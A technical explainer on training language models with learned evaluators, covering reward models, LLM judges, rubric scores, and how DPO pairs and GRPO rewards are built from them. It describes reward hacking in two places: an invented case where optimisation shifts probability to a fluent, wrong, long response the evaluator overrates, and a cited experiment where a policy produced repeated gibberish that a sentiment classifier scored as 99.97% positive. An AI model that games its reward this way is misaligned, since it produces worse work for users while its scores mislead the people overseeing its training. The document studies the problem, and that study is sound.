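# Training language models with a learned evaluator: DPO pairs and GRPO rewards

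## Policies, preferences and learned evaluators

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can be improved using a learned evaluator, a second model that scores or compares the language model's responses. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce more responses like those that scored well. Two algorithms are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. The same evaluator can provide the training signal for either algorithm, so we can compare how each one uses the evaluator's scores, including the wrong ones.

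### A policy and its responses

A prompt is the text the model responds to, such as a question, an instruction or the opening of a story. The model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

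*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a language model can be treated as a policy. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards for them, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the text begins with a prompt x, the language model gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, so the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

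Sampling a model twice on the same prompt usually gives two different responses, and training can move probability from the worse one to the better one. Some evidence suggests that this shift accounts for most of training's effect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues sampled K answers to each question from a mathematics model before and after training. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the K answers was right did not improve. They took this as a sign that training had raised the probability of correct responses the model could already produce, and had added little fundamental ability. The result comes from one model on two sets of school and competition problems, so it may not hold everywhere.

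### Tasks without an answer key

For some prompts, a short program can score the response. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems that come with reference answers. Their program marks each answer right or wrong, and accepts 1/2 where the reference has 0.5. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no learned evaluator because a deterministic function scores the answer (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). But even this kind of scoring can be noisy, as it is when that paper matches responses to open-domain questions against stored answers.

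Most requests are harder than that to check against a reference answer. Lanchantin and colleagues drew their other prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, where no single reference answer exists. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended, including creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations. This figure is roughly the share of requests for which no program can determine whether the response as a whole is good, though parts of some responses, such as explanations, can be checked.

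*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg to show why scoring rules are hard to write by hand. If the designer writes a simple formula that roughly captures success, the robot can end up satisfying the formula without doing what the designer wanted. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg even if they cannot specify one or cook one by remote control. A person could in principle score every attempt, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a model that predicts the comparisons, and used that model to supply the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough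 to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

### What an evaluator supplies

An evaluator assesses responses when there is no answer key. It takes a prompt and either scores one response or picks the better of two. A reward model is an evaluator, usually trained on human preferences, that outputs one number per response. A judge is a language model that evaluates by generating a verdict or a grade, often with a rubric, a list of criteria that the response should meet. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge answers true or false for each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers.

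Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning from human comparisons to large language models. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. An earlier version of their study had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which worked badly because two good raters would use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed and raters adjusted to the new material. Comparisons avoid most of these problems and yield a usable reward model from a moderate number of labels. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to teach a style of writing and 60,000 for summaries. The reward models in *RRC* (2026), a recent work on open-ended chat, trained on about 40,500 labelled examples.

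People usually argue that an evaluator can recognise good responses that the policy struggles to write because judging is easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction. They had a model write N stories for one prompt and compare them all in pairs, then kept the story with the most wins. From N = 2 upwards, the selected story beat a single story generated without selection more than half the time. The margin grew with N and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.2 judged which story was better, so the result strictly shows only that a small model can pick out stories that a stronger model also prefers.

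The qualification matters because nobody can observe the true quality that the evaluator is meant to measure. Experiments use a gold standard instead: a human label, an answer key or a stronger judge that the experimenters treat as correct. Human labels are themselves unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four texts, pairs of hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries, against 25% by chance. Pairs of the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues say that about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated mathematics dataset are wrong.

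### An invented example with eight responses

In this invented example, one prompt has eight responses, A to H. Each response has an evaluator score and a rank for true quality, from 8 (best) to 1 (worst). No real experiment could measure true quality directly.

| Response | Evaluator's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 3 |
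| G | 5 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 4 |

Response A is fluent, wrong and 600 tokens long. Response H is 150 tokens long and mostly right.

Eight responses make 28 pairs. The evaluator ties three of them (B with C, D with E, F with G) and puts 17 of the remaining 25 in the right order, or 68%. Six of the eight mistakes come from placing A above better responses, and the other two from placing F and G above H. Among B to G, the evaluator makes no ordering mistakes, although it misses the differences within its three ties. A single accuracy figure does not show where the mistakes fall, which matters a lot once an algorithm uses the scores.

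### The objective both methods share

If the evaluator were perfect, training could simply aim for the highest average score. Since it is not, both DPO and GRPO in their original forms descend from an objective with a brake on it. Write r(x, y) for the evaluator's score of response y to prompt x. The aim is to find the policy π that will

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E stands for the average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed earlier model, usually the one from which this stage of training began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same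 and becomes large when the policy concentrates on responses that the reference would rarely give. A larger β penalizes this divergence more strongly.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a policy trained without it might collapse to a few high-scoring responses. Ziegler and colleagues had already shown both failures in one experiment. They trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy continued three different passages with the same line of gibberish, which contained the words "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier's mean score for the policy's output corresponded to 99.97% positive.

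The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(r / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant for that prompt. The eight responses show what this does. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that they are the only responses possible and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 12.5%. With β = 10, the best policy gives A a probability of about 17%. With β = 2 the figure is 40%, and with β = 1 it is 71%. Between the reference policy and the policy for β = 1, the average score rises from 6 to 8.3, while average true quality falls from 4.5 to 3.3, which is a small case of what researchers call reward hacking. (True quality is only a ranking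 here, so its average should not bear much weight.) The optimiser has made no error in this calculation. It has found the exact maximum of the objective, and the fault lies in the score of A.

The solution depends only on the ratio of score to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless one knows the scale of the scores. Instead of fixing β, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β during training to meet it. Some later work drops the penalty, and the GRPO-style objective that Motwani and colleagues write down has no KL term.

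### One evaluator, two routes

Early work optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used PPO as the last of three steps, after training on demonstrations and training a reward model. People preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had not gone through these steps. The result did much to make the procedure standard. However, PPO takes a lot of computation because it samples new responses throughout training and also trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect.

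DPO, published in May 2023, requires neither sampling during training nor a second network to estimate the expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy can be trained directly on preference pairs with a classification loss and, under a standard model of how preferences arise, aim at the same optimum. In their version, people label the pairs and there is no separate reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that other language models can also supply the labels, which is how an evaluator is used in DPO. GRPO, published in February 2024, keeps the sampling but replaces the second network's estimate with the average score of several responses to the same question. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a trained reward model, although many later users of GRPO have replaced the reward model with an answer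 checker.

Side by side, the two routes from one evaluator look like this:

- **DPO:** sample responses → score each one → pair a high scorer (chosen) with a low scorer (rejected) → train the policy on the pair
- **GRPO:** sample a group from the current policy → score each one → compare each score with the group's mean → reinforce responses above the mean and suppress those below → sample again

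Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat DPO as a separate line of work from PPO and GRPO because it replaces the average-reward objective with one computed from preference data. This separation is compatible with the shared optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derive, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO does not guarantee how much a given fall in its loss will raise the expected reward.

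Their own experiment follows the arrangement in the list, with a single reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scoring responses to the WildChat prompts. For GRPO they used the raw scores as rewards, and for DPO they took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. With the eight invented responses, DPO would treat A as chosen and H as rejected, and GRPO would most strongly increase the probability of A and decrease that of H. Both methods would favour A over H, although H is the better response.

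## How an evaluator turns a response into a score

The scores of the eight invented responses could have come from a reward model, from a judge that grades responses or compares them, or from a rubric. Each kind of evaluator computes its scores differently, and the method determines which scores are comparable, how often two responses tie, and how much compute each score takes.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

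Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, note, this training often uses a ranking loss such as the one derived from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two competitors of unequal strength. The model makes the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₂ depend on the difference between their scores:

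P( y₁ preferred to y₂ | x ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

If response A scores 9 and response H scores 3, but a labeller rightly chose H, the reward model gives that choice a probability of about 0.25%. The loss is then about 6, and the update lowers A's score and raises H's. If the labeller had chosen A, the loss would have been close to zero and the update would have changed almost nothing. The largest updates therefore come from the pairs that the reward model misranks by the widest margin.

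The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt, so that 9 and 3 become 109 and 103, doesn't change the loss. Training can therefore teach the evaluator how far apart the scores of two responses to a prompt should be, but it leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores arbitrary. A poem that scores 7 is not necessarily a better response than an answer about tax that scores 5.

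This rarely causes trouble for DPO or GRPO. A ranking stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and the constant c disappears in the subtraction:

( r_i + c ) − ( mean + c ) = r_i − mean

Response A is 3 points above the mean of its group whether that mean is 6 or 106. The constant can cause problems if someone applies the same cut-off to every prompt, for example by discarding all responses that score below 5.

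Multiplying the scores does change the predicted preferences. Doubling them turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead, which raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. The loss thus ties the scale of the scores to how consistently labellers prefer one kind of response to another. Where labellers never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so the scores spread until training ends or an added penalty stops them. Two reward models that rank responses identically can therefore need different values of β.

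### Judges that give a grade

A judge can grade a response on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 9. Because the grade is a token, the judge computes a probability for every possible grade before it outputs one. The simplest method takes the most likely grade and ignores the rest. The alternative is the expected score, which multiplies each grade g by its probability p(g) and adds up the results:

s = Σ g · p(g)

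If a judge gives the grades 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected score is 3.0 + 2.8 + 0.8 = 6.6. A second response might get 5, 6 and 7 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for an expected score of 5.7. The most likely grade is 6 in both cases, so the simpler method of scoring by the most likely grade gives the two responses the same score. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes this as a loss of information, since different distributions over the grades produce the same output.

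*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares scoring a response by the mean of the judge's distribution over grades with scoring it by the most likely grade. The paper tests four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two sets of response pairs with known preferences, and gives half credit for a tie. Across judges, prompts and types of task, the mean beat the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. When judges graded single responses on a nine-point scale without reasoning first, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

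Almost all of this gain seems to come from ties. Using the most likely grade, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those. A tie already earns half credit, so breaking these ties adds about 3.7 points of accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 6.7 points out of 7.1.

A longer scale does not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues used 99 grades instead of nine and took the most likely grade as the score, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly, to 20%, for GPT-4o. Ties may persist because a model given 99 grades still puts most of its probability on a few of them.

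### One response at a time, or two

In pointwise evaluation, the judge grades each response separately, while in pairwise evaluation it sees two responses together and picks the better one. A group of eight needs eight pointwise gradings, but comparing every response with every other takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons. Many judges also tend to favour the response in a particular position, first or second, so Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which would bring the count to 56. For groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, one order alone would take 2,016 comparisons.

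In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded each response in a group of eight with the share of comparisons it won against the other seven. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge. Finding only the best and worst of eight responses for a DPO pair takes ten comparisons, provided that the verdicts do not contradict each other. After four first-round comparisons, a knockout tournament among the winners finds the best response, and another among the losers finds the worst.

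Win rates also give different information from grades. Suppose a pairwise judge agreed with the scores of the eight invented responses and split ties evenly. A would win all its comparisons and get a reward of 1, B would get 0.79, and D would get 0.50. A's two-point lead over B would become 0.21, while B's one-point lead over D would become 0.29. A response with an inflated score, such as A, therefore gains less of an advantage, but a response that really is far better than the rest also loses its margin.

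Whether a judge is more accurate when it compares responses or grades them separately depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate on RewardBench when it picked the better of two responses and 88.0% accurate when it graded them separately. Their smaller judges often did better with separate grades. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for evaluation, was 81.6% accurate when it graded responses separately without reasoning. Its accuracy was 75.4% when it reasoned before picking a winner and 33.4% when it picked a winner without reasoning.

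A judge can also contradict itself between grading and comparing, by giving X the higher grade and then preferring Y in a direct comparison. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to avoid this. They first taught it to follow a rubric, reason and give a verdict. They then used DPO to make its verdicts less sensitive to order, length and formatting, and GRPO to reward agreement between its grades and its comparisons. On a test set with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with people rose from 69.6% before training to 76.8% after it, or to 74.5% without the GRPO stage. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the judge contradicted itself less often.

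A third option is to put the whole group into one prompt and ask for a list of scores. Lu and colleagues do this with groups of eight, using the policy as its own judge. They train it to judge by giving it sets of responses with a known order and rewarding it with Kendall's τ, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For the eight invented scores, τ is (17 − 8) / 28, or about 0.32. One call replaces 28, but with their limit of 4,096 tokens per response, eight responses can fill more than 32,000 tokens of the prompt.

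### From a rubric to a score in Rubric-ARROW

A single grade for overall quality doesn't show what the judge rewarded. A rubric does, but the evaluator then has to combine the verdicts on its criteria into one number. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes an evaluator of the same name that does this with two models, both built from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

The first model, the rubric generator, receives only the prompt and writes a list of criteria. Some are hard rules, such as a word limit that the user set, and carry a weight of 3. Others are principles, such as clear organisation, and carry a weight of 1. The second model, the judge, receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. For each criterion k it gives a verdict a_k, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", along with a short rationale. The basic score is the weighted average of the verdicts:

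s = Σ w_k a_k / Σ w_k

This formula produces many ties, because it has few possible values. A rubric with two hard rules and four principles allows 64 patterns of verdicts but only 11 different scores. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each verdict with a probability margin, the probability of the token "true" minus the probability of the token "false":

d_k = p_k(true) − p_k(false)

The margin ranges from −1 to 1, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The following made-up example has three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 1, and assumes that the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1.

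| Criterion | Weight | Response 1: probability of "true" | Response 1: margin | Response 2: probability of "true" | Response 2: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Third | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Both responses pass the first two criteria and fail the third, so yes/no scoring gives each of them (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. With margins, the first response scores (1.6 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.45 and the second scores (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.15. Margins break the tie in favor of the first response because the judge was more confident that it met the first two criteria.

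However, the evaluator's confidence that a response meets a criterion may not reflect how well the response meets it. If a criterion asks for at least one source, a response with one source and a response with ten could both get a margin close to 1. A response that meets a vaguely worded criterion very well could get a smaller margin.

### Training the generator and the judge from preference pairs

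Preference pairs contain no scores or verdicts on criteria, so Jiang and colleagues have to train both models from the order alone. They begin with a warm-up on existing rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini, keeping only the pairs in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. They then alternate between training the two models for three rounds, using GRPO for both.

In the judge's phase, the rubric generator stays fixed. The judge scores each of the two responses several times, and its scores vary because it samples its output. A run on the chosen response gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score. A run on the rejected response gets 1 if its score is below the chosen response's average. All other runs get 0. Suppose three runs give the chosen response 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and three give the rejected response 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. The averages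 are 0.3 and 0.2. The runs that gave 0.1 to the chosen response and 0.4 to the rejected one therefore get 0, and GRPO reinforces the other four.

Comparing each run with an average makes the reward less noisy. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the noise is normally distributed with the same spread σ for both responses and the true gap between their scores is Δ, a run earns its reward with probability

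Φ( Δ / ( σ √(1 + 1/n) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of runs per response. When the gap equals the spread, this probability is 76% for one run and 82% for six, and it can never exceed 84%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few runs.

In the generator's phase, the judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for one prompt, and the judge scores both responses under each. A rubric receives +1 if the chosen response gets the higher score and −1 otherwise. If the rubrics that receive +1 average at least five criteria, the shortest of them receives 1.1 instead, which discourages padding without rewarding very short lists.

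Neither reward measures whether the individual verdicts are correct. A judge that passes the wrong criteria but reaches the right total gets the same reward as one that judges every criterion correctly. The preference data can therefore support the claim that the scores rank responses well, but not that each verdict is an accurate explanation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the ranking on ten measures from eight benchmarks for evaluators. Averages for the main systems were:

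| Evaluator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B with a rubric, untrained, pointwise | 57.3 |
| Rubric-ARROW after the warm-up only | 69.3 |
| Rubric-RM, an earlier trained rubric evaluator | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1 |
| RM-R1-32B, a reasoning judge four times as large | 74.0 |
| Rubric-ARROW, majority vote of five runs | 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.5 |

In Jiang and colleagues' results, the warm-up, which uses verdicts from GPT-5-mini, accounts for 12.0 of the 15.8 points gained over the untrained pipeline. The alternating stage uses only preference pairs, which they present as a way to avoid dependence on stronger models. It adds the other 3.8 points, which is still a useful gain. They then used the finished evaluator both to build DPO pairs and to supply GRPO rewards.

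Pointwise rubric scoring can go badly without such training. In another of their comparisons, they prompted GPT-4.1-Mini to write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to apply them. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, this pipeline picked the right response in 82.2% of pairs when it compared the two responses directly, but in 44.8% when it scored them separately. Random guessing would give 50%, so the benchmark probably counted many ties as errors.

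### What breaks a tie, and whether it helps

When two responses tie, DPO has no preferred response and GRPO treats both the same. Breaking the tie helps only if it picks the better response more often than chance. Jiang and colleagues checked this on InfoBench and IFBench, two tests of instruction following, with random scores as the control. On InfoBench, yes/no scoring had tied 140 pairs. Margins resolved 98 of them correctly, and random scores resolved 63. On IFBench, there were 115 ties, of which margins resolved 68 correctly and random scores 67. The InfoBench result is well beyond what luck would produce, but the IFBench result provides little evidence that margins hold useful information about the tied pairs.

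In defence of the method, Jiang and colleagues point out that random scores ruined many pairs that yes/no scoring had already ranked correctly, keeping only 160 of 312 on InfoBench, while margins kept 305. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the control assigned random scores to every pair. Anyone breaking ties at random would leave the untied pairs alone. Their counts allow a fairer comparison:

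| Method | InfoBench, correct out of 488 | IFBench, correct out of 444 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no scores, with a coin toss for ties (expected) | 382 (78%) | 313 (70%) |
| Margins for every pair | 408 (84%) | 315 (71%) |
| Yes/no scores, with margins only for ties | 410 (84%) | 323 (73%) |

On InfoBench, margins beat a coin toss by about five percentage points. On IFBench, applying them to every pair gains almost nothing, because it reverses 21 correct rankings and fixes only 13 wrong ones. Using margins only to break ties does slightly better on both benchmarks.

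Evidence from other judges is more favourable. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares yes/no scores with the probability that each criterion is satisfied, which gives the same ranking as the margin whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one. One measure is how often the top-scoring response is truly the best in its group, with a tie for first place earning the average credit of a random choice. With Mistral-7B as the judge, probabilities raised this figure from 68.1% to 89.9% on one dataset and from 54.1% to 71.7% on another. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the gains were only 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Probabilities therefore helped the weaker judge much more, perhaps because its yes/no verdicts are often wrong as well as coarse.

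When a judge is confident, most of the probabilities it gives are close to 0 or 1, so the scores are almost yes/no again. In one group that Fan and colleagues plotted, 23 of 24 scores were at one extreme or the other. To address this, they start with the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which has no upper or lower bound. They sort these values within a group, split them into a low and a high cluster, and cut off everything below the low cluster's median or above the high cluster's. With Mistral-7B on the first dataset, this put 77.2% of groups in exactly the right order, compared with 74.6% for probabilities and 31.4% for yes/no scores.

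The same work shows that a rubric criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for those that do not. If that gap is 1.8 for a criterion of weight 1 and 0.6 for a criterion of weight 2, the lower-weighted criterion has more influence, at 1.8 against 1.2. When Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the gaps using correct labels, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gap had also magnified the noise in that criterion's scores.

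Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, break ties without token probabilities by treating criteria like exam questions. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the pattern of passes and failures, so two responses that pass the same number of criteria can score differently if they passed different ones. In a test where all criteria separated responses equally sharply, the method distinguished 83.3% of pairs with equal pass counts on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts. It could not break the tie in the worked example above, because both responses have the same pattern of verdicts.

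The method also reduces the number of judge calls a detailed rubric requires. Yazdani and colleagues call the judge once per criterion for every response, so scoring eight responses on ten criteria takes 80 calls. By judging the most informative criteria first, they could skip 21% of the criteria, and the resulting group-relative rewards still had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the full rubric.

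All these methods add up or weigh criteria as if they were independent, but *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that they often depend on each other. For example, if one criterion is a correct diagnosis and another is a clear explanation of it, a response with the wrong diagnosis can still earn points for explaining it clearly. Scoring each criterion more finely doesn't prevent this.

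### What reasoning before scoring costs

A judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a grade, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a brief explanation first lowered accuracy in 30 of the 40 cases where judges scored responses and the mean grade determined the result. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at grading single responses on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The explanation narrowed the spread of the grades, so the mean added less information beyond the most likely grade. However, except for Prometheus-2-7B, these judges weren't trained to reason about grades, and all of them are now old.

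Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it grade responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models first learned to imitate its reasoning and grades, then trained with GRPO on a reward that shrinks with the square of the error. If a judge gives a 6 where the gold standard gave an 8, its reward is 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95. The judges for the main experiments had 4 and 8 billion parameters. To train a policy, Liu and colleagues used the judge's expected grade for each response as the reward.

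More reasoning brought the 8-billion-parameter judge closer to the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Going from medium to high effort adds 3.3 points but takes about five times as many tokens. A 14-billion-parameter judge that Liu and colleagues trained to grade without reasoning reached 87.8, so on this measure a larger model can replace most of the reasoning. The measure also favours imitation, because the judges learned from the reasoning of the model that served as the gold standard. It does not measure how well the judges agree with people.

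A reasoning judge takes a lot of compute because it has to reason about every response the policy samples. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues report that Rubric-ARROW processed 100 samples in 28 seconds, while reasoning judges of about the same size took between 171 and 260 seconds. They took the reasoning judges' times from an earlier paper, so differences in hardware or settings may account for part of the gap.

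## Building chosen and rejected pairs for DPO

After an evaluator scores a set of responses, DPO needs two of them, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The training loss uses these labels but not the scores.

### From the shared objective to the DPO loss

The best policy for the shared objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r / β) and divides by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turn this formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

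r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy can therefore be read as the scores for which it would be the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues call β log( π / π_ref ) the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. However, it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Write y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one, and m for the margin between their implicit rewards:

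m = β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) )

Putting m into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( m )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. Minimizing it on the labels produces a policy that is already optimal for the fitted rewards, so no reinforcement learning is needed afterward.

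The gradient shows what a training step does. Each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β · σ( −m ) · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

The part in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log probability by 10 and lowered the rejected response's by 10, m is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If both changes were reversed, m would be −2 and the weight 0.88. The pairs that the policy orders most wrongly therefore get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

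This order is relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and training has cut this ratio to 100. The policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response, but m is already positive, at about 0.23, and the weight has begun to fall. The choice of reference therefore matters. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that sampled the responses. When that model is unavailable, they first train a reference on the chosen responses.

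### The missing score gap

A scores 9 and H scores 3, a gap of 6 points. Another pair might score 6.6 and 6.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator prefers the higher-scored response with a probability of about 99.8% in the first pair and 52.5% in the second. DPO gives both pairs the same label and the same loss, and the same weight at the first step. But with β = 1, the best policy under the shared objective multiplies the odds of A against H by e⁶, or about 400, and the odds of the higher-scored response in the second pair by only 1.1.

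Disagreement among human labellers would keep the margin of a close pair small, but an evaluator that ranks by score gives the same label every time. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. If each response appears in only one pair, the loss approaches its minimum only as every margin grows without limit. This holds for any β, though a larger β can slow the growth. Fisch and colleagues argue that real training comes close to this case, since a policy has billions of parameters and most pairs have a single label. Thus, when DPO trains on an evaluator's rankings, nothing in its loss makes it stop at the optimum it shares with GRPO.

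Their remedy is to train on the gap itself. For any two responses y₁ and y₂, with m now the margin of y₁ over y₂, the loss is

loss = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )²

For A and H the target margin is 6, and for the close pair it is 0.1. A margin above or below the target raises the loss. Neither response needs to be labelled chosen or rejected, and even tied pairs are useful. B and C both score 7, so their target margin is 0, which keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues call the method reward model distillation and prove that, if the pairs cover every prompt and every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss also maximises the shared objective. The proof does not need the Bradley-Terry model. No real dataset has that coverage, so the proof does not guarantee that a training run will reach this policy.

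The method takes little more compute than DPO once a reward model exists, because the reward model can score all the stored responses once, in parallel, before training starts. Fisch and colleagues note that Mao and colleagues independently derived the same loss for stored responses, and that the REBEL algorithm applies it to newly generated ones. A better-known alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is a special case in which the chosen response always scores 1 and the rejected one 0. IPO therefore gives the margin a finite target, but the same one for every pair.

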